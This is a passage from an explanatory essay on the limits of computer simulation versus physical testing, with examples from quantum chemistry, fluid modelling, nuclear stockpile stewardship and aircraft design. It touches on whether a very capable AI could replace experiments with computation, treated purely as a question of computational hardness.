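The last figure is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰. Each extra particle doubles the memory needed, so a computer with a thousand times as much memory can handle only ten more particles.

An experimenter can measure how a real sample of 300 interacting particles behaves without making such a list. Quantum matter differs from Moore's ball because a trial can give an answer that nobody could reach by exact calculation on an ordinary computer.

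### What chemists do instead

Chemists rarely attempt the exact calculation. The most common alternative, *density functional theory*, uses the density of electrons at each point in space instead of every combination of electron positions. The density is in principle enough to find a molecule's lowest energy, but nobody knows the exact formula for how the electrons' effects on one another contribute to that energy, so chemists use approximations. In standard versions, the amount of computation grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons instead of exponentially.

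The simplest of these formulas treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform sea. It works well for many purposes, but it badly underestimates *band gaps*. A semiconductor's band gap is the energy it takes to free an electron to carry current, and it determines, for example, the colour of an LED. Silicon's is about 1.1 electronvolts, and the formula gives roughly half that. Germanium's is about 0.7, and the formula gives almost none, as if germanium were a metal. A method called GW is much more accurate, though it can still be wrong by 10% or so. Its computing time typically grows as the fourth power of the number of electrons, so a material with ten times as many takes ten thousand times as long.

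These are model errors, and they arise because the exact equation, though known, takes too much computation to solve. People solve a different equation instead and then have to find out how wrong it is, either by measuring real materials or by doing a more exact calculation on a few small cases.

More careful approximations can work surprisingly well. Bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia with an enzyme. Its active part, the FeMo-cofactor, is a cluster containing seven iron atoms and one molybdenum atom. The cluster has many unpaired electrons, and some researchers thought ordinary computers couldn't simulate it. A model of it that needs 152 quantum bits became a standard target for future quantum computers. A complete description of the state of 152 two-state particles would take about 6 × 10⁴⁵ numbers.

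Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy and its implications*, estimated the model's lowest energy on ordinary computers. They aimed for an accuracy of 1 kilocalorie per mole, the usual standard in chemistry, which is about 1% of the strength of a bond between two carbon atoms. They found that the cluster has many competing states, but each is fairly simple. The metal atoms' spins can line up in 35 ways, and there are 78,750 ways to arrange the electrons before allowing for electrons that two atoms share. So the main task was to rank the states. They ran hundreds of calculations that each needed little computing time, kept the lowest-energy candidates, and compared those with more and more accurate methods.

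The final figure is an extrapolation. The lowest energy Zhai and colleagues reached directly with one of their two main methods was almost 9 kilocalories per mole higher. The model also leaves out most of the surrounding protein and the motion of the atoms, so an experiment could not measure its total energy.

### What quantum computers would change

A quantum computer stores its data in quantum particles, so it can represent n particles with about n of its own instead of a long list of numbers. It could simulate how they change over time with work that grows as a modest power of n. This could remove much of the need for rough formulas in chemistry.

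A quantum computer wouldn't remove every difficulty. Each run gives only one measured result, so researchers would have to repeat the run many times to estimate the probability of each outcome. Chemists usually want a molecule's lowest-energy state, and no known method finds it efficiently in the worst cases, even on a quantum computer. There is no known fast quantum method for problems like finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A quantum computer also can't decide undecidable questions, make the measurement of a chaotic system's starting state more precise, or correct a model that leaves something out.

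### Does hardness make experiments unavoidable?

*Contra EY* argues that even a very capable AI would have to experiment, because some problems require so much computation. The argument comes from a reader's comment and relies on *NP-hard* problems. An NP-hard problem, such as finding the shortest round trip, is at least as hard as anything in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Nearly all computer scientists believe that P, the class that includes predicting rule 110, is smaller than NP, and therefore that no method solves every case of an NP-hard problem both exactly and quickly.

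According to the argument, an AI could replace experiments with simulation only if physical processes are computable and the AI could compute them efficiently. Computing them efficiently would require either that P equals NP or that none of the problems the AI needs to solve is NP-hard, and the reader thinks neither is likely. Fast methods exist, but they give good answers instead of perfect ones, often with no guarantee of how good. The reader's example is a tool for circuit designers that cut a three-hour calculation to three seconds and was 94% accurate. Engineers would use it day to day, but they would still run the slow simulation before sending a design to the factory, and even then the finished board might not work.

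The example supports the modest conclusion that approximate simulations leave some risk. NP-hardness adds little to this conclusion, because physical processes can't be relied on to solve NP-hard problems either. Finding the lowest-energy arrangement of a *spin glass*, a magnetic alloy with conflicting forces between its atoms, is NP-hard in general. A real spin glass gets stuck in some other arrangement as it cools. An experiment therefore shows what the sample does without finding the lowest-energy arrangement, and a simulation doesn't have to find it either to predict what the sample does. The exponential growth in the computation needed for quantum simulation is a stronger argument for experiments, because real particles do follow the exact quantum law.

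That argument has limits too. One contributor to the thread notes that an efficient way to simulate every quantum system would also simulate a quantum computer, and could therefore break much of the encryption used on the internet. Most experts therefore doubt that one exists. Another replies that a useful molecule doesn't have to rely, as a quantum computer does, on a delicately arranged combination of a vast number of states. The FeMo-cofactor partly supports this, since its many states turned out to be simple.

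### Hard in theory, often easy in practice

The most general reply is that hardness results describe the worst case. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists methods people already use to get around them. Some are fast on typical cases, some exploit the special features of one kind of problem, and some find a nearly perfect answer rather than the best one. Researchers have found the exact shortest round trip through 85,900 places. By 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible.

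Branwen's essay quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who observes that computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s and that computational chemistry is still hard. This is because the work in an exact quantum calculation grows exponentially with the number of particles, so a trillionfold increase in computing power allows only about 40 more two-state particles. With a method whose work grows as the cube of the number of electrons, the same increase allows ten thousand times as many electrons. Nearly all the benefit of faster computers has therefore gone to approximate methods. Branwen replies to Naam that chemists use approximations anyway.

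Whether an approximation is good enough depends on the question. The route planners could prove that no route was more than 0.05% shorter than theirs. Density functional theory gives no such guarantee, and Zhai and colleagues note that its predictions about the FeMo-cofactor depend heavily on which approximate formula the chemist chooses. Small errors in energy can also cause large errors in predicted reaction rates. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole in the energy barrier changes the predicted rate about fivefold.

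Some readers of *Contra EY* suggest that a designer needs only the odds of each outcome. That is often enough for the weather. But one reader objects that two chemicals may always react to give the same product, and the designer may not know which. Spreading the odds over all the possible products would not help build anything. Another reader, who simulates materials for a living, says that exact calculations are impossibly slow but approximate ones work quite well. Both readers can be right, since the approximations are reliable for some substances and poor for others.

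### Choosing parts that are easy to calculate

A designer doesn't have to predict every possible molecule. One contributor to the thread argues that an AI could choose designs whose behaviour is easy to simulate and allow a margin for error. For example, if the energy needed to break a carbon–carbon bond varies by 5% with its surroundings, the designer can supply 10% more than usual. Branwen makes a similar point about warehouse robots, which don't need to see as well as people do if the floor has barcodes.

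In chemistry, the margin works only if the parts that must survive are clearly stronger than the part that must break. An extra 10% will break the intended bond, but it may also break a neighbouring carbon–carbon bond under the same strain. A margin is harder to find when two reactions compete. Five per cent of a carbon–carbon bond's strength is about 4 kilocalories per mole, and an error of that size in the difference between two barriers can change the predicted ratio of their products several hundredfold. A designer can avoid this by choosing reactions whose barriers are much further apart, if suitable ones exist.

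The choice of materials matters in the same way. Molecules whose electrons are all paired, including most compounds of carbon and hydrogen, are usually much easier to calculate than clusters of metal atoms. A designer can build a stiff frame from the easier kind, but has less freedom with a catalyst for turning nitrogen into ammonia, because both the bacterial enzyme and the standard industrial catalyst depend on iron.

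## What a simulation needs from physical tests

A designer who chooses only molecules whose behaviour is easy to calculate still needs evidence that the real molecules behave as predicted. A model's results can differ from the real system's behaviour even when the starting state is known exactly, and the difference that remains in that case is called *model error*. It affected the older simulations in which falling plates never tumbled and the Newtonian calculations that gave Mercury a 60% chance of a collision.

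A faster computer reduces model error only if the modellers left something out to save computing time, as chemists do when they use density functional theory. Otherwise, finding out what is wrong with the model usually takes a physical test. The skepticism in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* is based on the amount of real-world data that an accurate simulation needs.

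### Inside a simulation of a water pipe

Suppose an engineer wants to simulate water flowing at one metre per second through a pipe 10 centimetres wide, to find out how strong a pump the pipe needs. The simulation uses the Navier–Stokes equations, which contain the fluid's density and viscosity but don't give their values, so the engineer takes them from laboratory measurements. Water is about a third less viscous at 40°C than at 20°C, so the values have to be measured at the temperature of the water in the pipe.

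The engineer also needs *boundary conditions*, which describe what happens at the edges of the simulated region. For the pipe, they include the pressure at each end, the shape of the wall, and the fact that water touching the wall doesn't move. Some of this information has to come from the actual pipe. For example, limescale roughens the wall and slows the flow, but the simulation can't account for it unless the engineer includes it.

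Turbulence is harder to simulate. At this speed the water is full of eddies, the smallest less than a tenth of a millimetre across. A simulation of every eddy would need billions of boxes for even a short length of pipe, and the amount of computation grows roughly as the cube of the flow speed. Engineers therefore usually use boxes too large to show the small eddies. These eddies still affect the flow because they mix fast water from the middle of the pipe with slow water from near the wall.

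The usual remedy, as an early edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* explains, is to add an *eddy viscosity*, which treats the water as more viscous than it really is. The meteorologist Joseph Smagorinsky proposed a widely used formula for it in 1963:

eddy viscosity = (CΔ)²S.

Here Δ is the width of a box, S measures how sharply the velocity changes from place to place, and C is a pure number. The Navier–Stokes equations don't determine C. A calculation for idealised turbulence far from any wall gives about 0.17, but modellers found that about 0.1 works better for flow along a channel. Because the formula squares C, using 0.17 instead of 0.1 makes the eddy viscosity almost three times as large.

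C is thus a shortcut, a number fitted to experiments or more detailed simulations. Climate models contain many such shortcuts, for example for how fast raindrops fall and how cloudy a box of air becomes as its average humidity rises. A fitted number may work very well in conditions like those it was fitted to, but it may not work elsewhere.

### Verification and validation

*Verification* means checking that a program solves its equations correctly. *Validation* means comparing the program's results with measurements to check that the equations describe the real system well enough for the purpose.

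The engineer can verify the pipe program by testing it on slow, smooth flow, which has an exact formula. Turbulent flow has no such formula, so the engineer keeps the equations the same and runs the program with smaller and smaller boxes. Suppose it gives a pressure drop of 104 units at first, then 101 with boxes half as wide, then 100.25 with boxes half as wide again. Each halving cuts the remaining error to a quarter, so the results are approaching 100, which is very probably the correct solution of the equations.

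If the real pipe were full of limescale and its pressure drop were 130, the results would still close in on 100 in the same way, because the engineer has compared the program only with its own equations. Passing verification therefore doesn't show whether the equations suit the pipe.

A match with measurements can also mislead if nobody has verified the program. If the real pressure drop were 104, the run with the largest boxes would match it, but only because the error from the large boxes happened to cancel an error in the equations. In another pipe the two errors probably wouldn't cancel.

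Babuška and Oden argue in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* (2006) that engineers can verify a program with a high degree of confidence, and that validation is the main bottleneck. The philosopher Eric Winsberg doubts that verification and validation are so separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (revised 2013) explains that modellers often compromise between the equations that best describe a system and those a computer can handle. They sometimes choose equations whose faults cancel the errors that come from calculating in steps, and adjust the equations and the method together until the results look right. This is trial and error on a computer, and it makes measurements more important because nobody can then defend the equations separately from the method.

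### Between the tests and beyond them

Measurements validate a model only for the conditions tested. Using the model between those conditions is called *interpolation*, and using it outside their range is called *extrapolation*.

Imagine a footbridge that engineers have loaded with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 tonnes. Each time they measured how far it sagged, to the nearest tenth of a millimetre, and they found 2.0 millimetres of sag for every tonne. In one model of the bridge, the sag s is always proportional to the load L, so s = 2L. In another, the bridge weakens as the load approaches 20 tonnes:

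s = 2L/(1 − (L/20)⁴).

| Load (tonnes) | Sag if always proportional (mm) | Sag if the bridge weakens (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 21.3 |
| 15 | 30.0 | 43.9 |
| 18 | 36.0 | 104.7 |
| 20 | 40.0 | collapse |

Both models match all five measurements. Their predictions also agree for a load of 3.5 tonnes, so the engineers can interpolate safely whichever model is right. But at 20 tonnes, one model predicts a sag of four centimetres and the other predicts a collapse.

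A single test with 10 tonnes would distinguish between the two models, but more tests of the same kind with up to 5 tonnes wouldn't. Measuring the sag at 5 tonnes to a hundredth of a millimetre would also work, since the models predict 10.00 and 10.04 millimetres. A precise test under mild conditions can therefore sometimes replace a trial under severe ones. However, the engineers would have to think of the second model first to know that the extra 0.04 millimetres mattered.

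The philosopher Wendy Parker argues that modellers should look for tests like these when they validate a simulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she complains that they often do little more than compare their results with the data. She wants them to ask whether the simulation would probably have failed the test if it were wrong. The original measurements on the bridge don't meet that standard, because a badly wrong model could match them.

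Interpolation can fail too, if the system changes abruptly between two tested values. London's Millennium Bridge swayed alarmingly from side to side when crowds crossed it on its opening day in 2000. When its engineers later tested it with growing numbers of walkers, the sway stayed small until there were about 160, then grew quickly. Tests with 50 and 100 people would have shown no sign of this increase.

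Engineers sometimes run a physical test mainly so that they can simulate other cases. *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* (Lee, 2026) describes a crash test at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, in which rockets drove a truck carrying mock nuclear weapons down a track and into a barrier. This was the second and last full-scale crash of the programme, and Sandia's engineers plan to use the data to build a simulation tool for many other kinds of crash. The tool should be most reliable for crashes that strain the truck in ways similar to the test.

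### Why nobody can prove a model true

In 1994 the US government was using computer models to judge whether nuclear waste would stay safely under Yucca Mountain in Nevada for thousands of years. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that nobody can prove such a model true. They used "verify" in its everyday sense of establishing the truth, and they accepted that programmers can check a model's mathematics.

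Part of their argument is about logic. Suppose someone promises to stay at home and work if it rains. Finding them at home doesn't show that it is raining, since they may have stayed in for another reason. Similarly, a correct prediction doesn't show that a model is right, because a different model may predict the same thing. A wrong prediction shows that something is wrong, but often not whether the fault lies in the main idea or in one of the many assumptions needed to apply it.

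The rest of the argument is that natural systems are *open*, meaning that a model of one always depends on things its makers know incompletely. A groundwater model, for example, must include how easily water passes through each block of rock. The blocks may be kilometres wide, but geologists usually measure much smaller pieces. Drilling everywhere wouldn't solve this, because so many holes would change how water moves through the rock.

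Modellers therefore adjust the unknown values until the model fits past observations. Some hold back half of the data to test the result, but Oreskes and colleagues say that the model almost always needs more adjustment at that stage, so the held-back data become part of the fitting. They cite a review of five cases in which hydrologists returned years later to check a model's forecasts and found that none of the five had been accurate. Typically, either the modellers had misunderstood the system or conditions had changed in ways they hadn't expected. Several models had also been fitted to records too short to show the full range of natural conditions.

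The logical point applies to every scientific theory, including Newton's laws, so it isn't a reason to distrust one model more than another. Engineers also don't need a model to be true when they validate it, only good enough for its purpose. Oreskes and colleagues reply that someone must then decide what is good enough. At Yucca Mountain the purpose was to meet government regulations, which might have been inadequate.

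Their evidence about openness and failed forecasts matters more, especially when a forecast reaches far beyond the data. Nobody can run a ten-thousand-year trial of a waste store, whereas engineers can test a bridge by adding another five tonnes.

### Can a simulation surprise anyone?

Philosophers also disagree about whether people can learn things from an experiment that they can't learn from a simulation. Morgan (2005) argues in *Experiments versus models* that they can, using examples from economics. In one series of experiments, many people chose a fairly safe bet over a riskier one with a larger prize, yet put a higher price on the risky bet. Economists first suspected a fault in the experiments, but the pattern kept appearing and they eventually accepted it as real.

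Morgan says that a model can surprise its makers, but only an experiment can "confound" them by producing something that existing theory can't explain. A model's makers can in principle trace even strange results back to what they built into it, but people in an experiment can behave in ways that nobody built in. Morgan adds that experimenters can draw stronger conclusions about the world because their subjects are made of the same stuff as it is.

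The philosopher Emily Parke denies that experiments are in general more surprising than simulations or support stronger conclusions. Simulations can surprise scientists too, because scientists don't know everything that follows from their own models and often use code that other people wrote. Chaos in Lorenz's three equations, for instance, was a major discovery made on a computer. Another philosopher, Adrian Currie, defends Morgan by distinguishing surprise at what a model implies from surprise at how a theory fares when tested against the world.

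Wendy Parker rejects the argument from shared material. In her view, the thing under study need only resemble its target in the ways relevant to the question. A laboratory tank of moist air is made of the same material as the atmosphere, but a computer model forecasts tomorrow's rain far better.

Sherrilyn Roush later defended experiments on different grounds. She compares an experimenter and a simulator with the same question, knowledge and skill. In 1909 Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired small, positively charged alpha particles at thin gold foil, and a few bounced back. Nobody then knew how positive charge was arranged inside an atom. A simulator would have had to assume an arrangement, and the result would have depended on that assumption, whereas the gold atoms in the experiment already had the right structure.

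On Roush's account, an experiment has an advantage over a simulation when something unknown affects the answer. If the simulator knows everything relevant, the experiment has no such advantage, although it can still show whether the simulator's knowledge is complete. Roush's argument doesn't rely on surprise. It also avoids Parker's objection, because a tank of air lacks many of the things that determine the weather.

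*Trustworthy simulations and their epistemic hierarchy* (2021) reaches a compatible view from particle physics. It examines the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists rely heavily on simulation, and lists seven requirements a simulation must meet before it can stand in for an experiment. It concludes that even a simulation that meets them all doesn't have equal standing with an experiment.

### An untested bomb and a mistaken forecast

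The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 without having tested the complete design. Its designers were confident it would work because the design was simple. They had measured the relevant properties of uranium in the laboratory and tested the non-nuclear parts separately. They also had too little enriched uranium to spare any for a full test.

The scientists who built the first atomic bombs were much less sure of the complicated design used against Nagasaki than of the simpler one used against Hiroshima, so they tested it first, in the New Mexico desert. Their bets on the power of the test explosion ranged from nothing to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT. The result was a little over 20,000 tons.

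The Hiroshima bomb shows that calculation and tests of individual parts can be enough, even for something new, if the design is simple and the question is only whether it will work. The same approach failed in the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected an explosion equivalent to about 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million. They had assumed that one ingredient of the fuel would contribute almost nothing, so they left out a nuclear reaction involving it. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died months later.

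The Bravo forecast was wrong because it left out a reaction, so checking the arithmetic or using a faster computer wouldn't have helped. Measuring the reaction in a laboratory could have corrected the forecast without exploding a bomb, but only if the designers had thought the reaction was worth measuring. The full test revealed it even though nobody was looking for it, just as the gold foil experiment revealed the structure of the atom.

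### What replaced nuclear tests

The United States held its last explosive nuclear test in September 1992. Since then, its weapons laboratories have maintained the country's warheads without one. They take some warheads apart every year to look for signs of ageing. They also run experiments. Some, held underground in Nevada, use plutonium but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Others use giant lasers to briefly produce extreme temperatures and pressures. The laboratories combine the results in supercomputer simulations. Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the head of US Strategic Command assess the warheads and report whether an explosive test is necessary. So far, officials have said that no test is necessary.

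The simulations still depend on data from past nuclear tests. The United States carried out more than 1,000 tests before it stopped, and the laboratories trust a simulation only after it has reproduced the results of those tests. As long as warheads stay close to tested designs, simulating them is mostly interpolation between known results.

Even a thousand tests are too few to establish the reliability of each weapon design by statistics alone. If a weapon works with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. To have 95% confidence that it works at least 95% of the time, testers need 0.95ⁿ to be below 0.05, which takes 59 straight successes. In *Why do we test things?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2008), the weapons analyst Geoff Forden counts 112 weapon designs and 1,054 tests, or about nine per design. Nine successes in nine tests would show, with the same confidence, only that a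 design works at least 72% of the time.

According to Forden, the tests were instead meant to train the designers' judgement, so that they could tell whether a weapon was reliable without testing it again. This assumes that engineers have tested the non-nuclear parts often enough, and that a nuclear explosion involves so many particles that chance differences between them average out. Critics have questioned the second assumption for one submarine warhead, the W-76. Two of its four development tests gave unexpected results. The designers retested the warhead after one of these, but after the other they changed a component and didn't test the warhead again.

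Judgement trained in this way is also disappearing. Someone who joined a weapons laboratory at 25 in the year of the last test is now 59, and younger designers have learned only from simulations and smaller experiments.

The programme is least certain where a warhead differs from anything in the test record, for example because it has aged. In 2006 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed experiments on plutonium, including samples made to age unusually fast. It concluded that the plutonium parts of most US warheads would last at least a century. The accelerated samples can stand in for old plutonium only if fast ageing has the same effects as slow ageing.

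Designers of new warheads deliberately depart from tested designs. In the 2000s the US government proposed a Reliable Replacement Warhead, which was supposed to enter service without an explosive test. Supporters said its designers could allow larger margins for error than cold-war warheads had. Critics replied that the government would be replacing tested weapons with an untested one, and that doubts about it could create pressure to resume testing. Congress cut off the money, and the project ended. The government says the W93, a submarine warhead now in development, will use nuclear components based on tested designs and won't need an explosive test.

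It is hard to say how much a design can differ from tested ones before its makers are extrapolating. The load on a footbridge is a single number, so anyone can see whether 10 tonnes is outside the tested range. But warheads can differ in many ways, and a new one may combine changes that each appeared in an earlier test but were never tested together. Its designers have to judge whether that matters.

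### The dispute over new tests

In October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) noted that the order was confusing, because the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads and already does so in many ways. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions, others that he meant missiles. Later statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary didn't clarify the order.

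Specialists interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full nuclear tests, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up. The United States carried out more than half of the world's approximately 2,000 nuclear explosions, while China carried out only about 45. New tests would therefore probably improve China's ability to check its simulations more than they would improve that of the United States.

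*The CTBT at 30* (2026), from the Arms Control Association, which campaigns against testing, describes the status of nuclear testing and the test ban in October 2026. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, has 188 signatories but isn't in force because nine states, including the United States, haven't ratified it. Inspectors therefore can't demand to visit a suspicious site at short notice. Early in 2026 the United States accused China of holding a very small nuclear test in June 2020. Earthquake-monitoring data from that day are inconclusive, and nobody has independently confirmed the accusation. Trump had threatened to resume US tests in response but hadn't done so by October.

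Both governments may be able to reduce the uncertainty without new nuclear explosions. In September, the NNSA, the agency that maintains US warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA 2026). A week later, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that the Trump administration was pressing for the US and China to let each other visit their nuclear sites.

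Some supporters of nuclear testing care more about what the warheads would do to modern equipment than about whether they work. Bolt (2026), in *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear Weapons Again*, reports that Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, wants new tests to find out how well today's technology would withstand a nuclear explosion. In 1962 the electromagnetic pulse from a US nuclear explosion high above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. Electronics have changed greatly since then, so predicting the effects of such a pulse today involves a good deal of extrapolation.

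But an underground test couldn't reproduce a pulse on that scale, and a 1963 treaty that the United States has ratified bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space. Engineers can expose single devices, and even whole aircraft, to artificial pulses on the ground. They can't do the same to a country's entire power grid, so they have to work out its response from tests of its parts.

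## Component tests, ground tests and simulation in aircraft and spacecraft

Aircraft and rocket makers can test a whole vehicle by flying it, whereas nobody can test a whole power grid against a nuclear pulse. But test flights are expensive and can kill people, so engineers test the parts first, then larger and larger assemblies, and only then fly the vehicle.

### From the workbench to the first flight

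Many rockets steer by swivelling their engine nozzles. Sensors measure how the rocket is turning and accelerating, a computer works out the correction, and actuators move the nozzles.

Engineers begin with component tests, which test one part on its own. They might freeze an actuator, shake it and operate it thousands of times. For software they write *unit tests*, which give one small piece of a program chosen inputs and check the results. Faults are cheapest to fix at this stage, and engineers can push a single part much harder than any flight would. But engineers choose the inputs, so a part can pass its tests and still fail on an input nobody expected.

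In an integrated test, engineers connect several parts and run them together, which can expose parts that work separately but not with each other. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one program on the ground calculated the push of the spacecraft's thrusters in pound-seconds and another read the figures as newton-seconds, a mistake of a factor of about 4.5. Both programs did their own arithmetic correctly. An integrated test on a workbench can't fully reproduce flight, though, because the rocket's sensors detect no motion.

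A *hardware-in-the-loop* test gets round this by connecting real equipment to a simulated flight. A computer calculates how the rocket would move and sends the flight computer the signals that the sensors would produce. The flight computer then commands the nozzles to move, and the simulation uses those movements to calculate the rocket's next motion. Engineers can fly the same mission hundreds of times, with a gust of wind in one run and a failed engine in another. But the air, the fuel and the bending of the rocket exist only in the simulation, so the test omits any force that the modellers left out.

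To measure such forces, engineers need physical copies. In a wind tunnel, they blow air over a scale model. How closely the flow matches that around the full-size vehicle depends largely on the *Reynolds number*, which is the air's speed times its density times the length of the object, divided by the air's viscosity. A one-twentieth-scale model in ordinary air at the same speed has one-twentieth the Reynolds number, so the air may become turbulent at a different place on the wing. A few tunnels make up the difference by using very cold, compressed nitrogen instead of air. The tunnel's walls and the model's supports also disturb the flow.

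For engines, the equivalent is a *static firing*, in which engineers clamp down an engine or a whole rocket stage and run it. The test produces real heat, vibration and fuel flow, but the hardware stays still and the air around it is dense. A firing at reduced thrust can also mislead. *Was Starship's Stage Zero a Bad Pad?* (Crump, 2023) describes how a test firing of SpaceX's Starship rocket at about half power did some damage to the concrete beneath it, while the full thrust of the first launch dug a crater.

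A flight test, like any physical trial, includes conditions that the engineers forgot to consider, but only those that occur on that flight. After a failure, the evidence may be hard to recover, for example if the wreckage fell in a swamp.

### A hundred parts and 4,950 pairs

Suppose a vehicle has 100 parts, and testing one part takes a day. The engineers finish in 100 days. But any part might interfere with any other. Each of the 100 parts has 99 possible partners, and counting every pair once gives

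100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs.

A system with 100 components has 4,950 possible pairs of components. Testing one pair a day would take more than thirteen years. Testing all 161,700 possible groups of three at the same rate would take over 440 years.

Most of these pairs never affect each other, so engineers can concentrate on parts that share a pipe, a wire or a bracket. But parts can also affect each other through heat, vibration or stray electrical signals, which don't appear on the wiring diagram. *After 40 Years Why Hasn't the Computer Replaced the Wind Tunnel?* (Kraft, 2010), written from a US Air Force test centre, reports that the major defects found late in an aircraft's development usually lie where two subsystems meet. Flight tests of a new military aircraft uncover ten structural flaws on average, even after extensive ground tests and heavy use of computers. Repairing them can cost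 up to $1 billion and delay the aircraft by a year or more.

Integrated tests need far fewer runs than the number of pairs suggests, because each run tests every pair of parts at once. Suppose each of 100 parts can be on or off. Each pair then has four combinations of settings, which makes 19,800 across all the pairs, yet ten runs are enough to try every one. The engineers leave every part off in the first run, then switch each part on in five of the other nine, choosing a different set of five for each part. There are 126 such sets, enough for 100 parts. Any two parts are on together at least once, because two sets of five runs chosen from nine must overlap. Each is also on at least once while the other is off, because the two sets differ.

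Ten runs can't cover the roughly 10³⁰ combinations of all 100 settings. Even a run with the right combination will miss a fault that appears only at a certain speed or temperature, unless the test reproduces that condition too.

### Fewer wings in the tunnel

Boeing's wing tests give a rough measure of how far simulation has replaced physical testing. According to a chart in *Contributions of CFD to the 787* (Ball, 2008), the number of wing designs the company tested in wind tunnels fell from 77 for the 757 and 767, around 1980, to 38 for the 737-300, 18 for the 777, and 11 each for the next generation of 737s and the 787. CFD is computational fluid dynamics, the simulation of flowing air or liquid. Boeing (2003) had predicted that it would need to test no more than a dozen wings for the 787.

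Testing a slight change in a wing's twist in a wind tunnel requires a new model, whereas a computer can try thousands of small changes. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan (2016), in *On the role and challenges of CFD in the aerospace industry*, write that Boeing's engineers had come to design wings by calculation, test very few, and use the tunnel to confirm the result. They still wanted confirmation because a 1% change in drag matters a great deal to an airline, and completely redesigning a wing after flight tests would be enormously expensive.

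Kraft reports that developing an aircraft in 2010 took as many wind tunnel hours as it had twenty years earlier, although the tunnels had become much more efficient. Engineers were testing fewer designs but measuring each one more thoroughly. The computers that control modern military aircraft need accurate figures for the forces at every combination of speed and angle, and wind tunnels are good at producing them. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan explain that the first result costs more from a tunnel than from a computer, because someone has to build and install the model, but that the tunnel becomes cheaper when engineers need results for hundreds of conditions.

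The number of wind tunnels closed is a poor measure of how far simulation has replaced wind-tunnel testing. NASA's Langley Research Center closed 22 tunnels between 1980 and 2012. *Role of Computational Fluid Dynamics and Wind Tunnels in Aeronautics R&D* (Malik and Bushnell, 2012) gives better calculation as one reason, but it also cites the cost of upkeep, fewer new aircraft, and NASA's decision to start charging for tunnel time.

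### When air stops following the wing

Calculation is most reliable when an airliner is cruising, because the air then follows the wing closely and turbulence stays in a thin layer near the surface. Malik and Bushnell point out that cruising is only a small part of the conditions an aircraft must be able to fly in.

Landing is much harder to calculate. The pilot slows down, raises the nose and extends flaps and slats from the edges of the wing to get more lift. As the nose rises further, the air eventually stops following the upper surface, and the lift drops. Engineers describe a wing's lift by a number C, the lift coefficient, and the highest value of C before this happens determines the slowest speed at which the aircraft can stay up:

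V = √(2W/(ρSC)).

Here W is the aircraft's weight, ρ is the air density and S is the wing area. A 5% error in the calculated highest C causes an error of about 2.5% in V. The stopping distance grows as the square of the speed, so its error is about 5%.

NASA set out to predict the highest C to within 5%. The usual method averages out all the turbulence and represents its effect with fitted shortcuts such as eddy viscosity, and it does badly once the air has separated from the wing. A newer method simulates the larger eddies and uses a shortcut only close to the surface. Coleman, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications*, summarise a workshop where specialists assessed it in May 2025. They agreed that the newer method had greatly improved predictions of maximum lift for realistic airliner shapes, and they listed several remaining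 problems:

- Programs still can't reliably predict where smooth flow along a wing turns turbulent.
- They also struggle to predict where air will separate from a smoothly curved flap.
- Nobody is sure how much the roughness of the wing's surface matters.
- At low nose angles, where the older method works well, the newer one is often worse.

The evidence for the successes is also limited. Many groups had tested their programs on the same research model of an airliner, worked together on it for a year, and compared their results with known measurements. According to Coleman and colleagues, nobody had yet shown that the newer method could predict the lift of a realistic wing that hadn't already served as a test case. The method may well work on other wings, but so far it has mostly been tested where people could check their answers as they worked.

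NASA's CFD Vision 2030 study, published in 2014, set milestones for improving flow calculations by 2030. The *CFD Vision 2030 Roadmap 2020 Report* found significant progress but many areas behind schedule. In a review of 2025 for Aerospace America, the committee that promotes the study's aims described encouraging progress on calculating maximum lift. It also reported that a NASA program could now calculate the air's forces on a spacecraft during a simulated flight. Engineers normally look up these forces in tables that take years of work and many hours of wind tunnel tests to compile.

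### What regulators accept

A manufacturer must show a regulator that a new airliner is safe. *Certification by analysis* replaces some of the flight tests used to show this with other evidence. Spalart and Venkatakrishnan stress that this evidence includes theory, ground tests and comparisons with earlier aircraft as well as simulation. Certification by analysis would save time and money and spare test pilots some dangerous flights.

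The US Federal Aviation Administration and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency have very similar rules for large airliners. Both let a manufacturer use calculations to show how an aircraft performs and handles, as long as the calculations are based on test results and are just as accurate. Both also accept calculations of a structure's strength if experience has shown that the method is reliable for that kind of structure. Otherwise the manufacturer has to test the structure.

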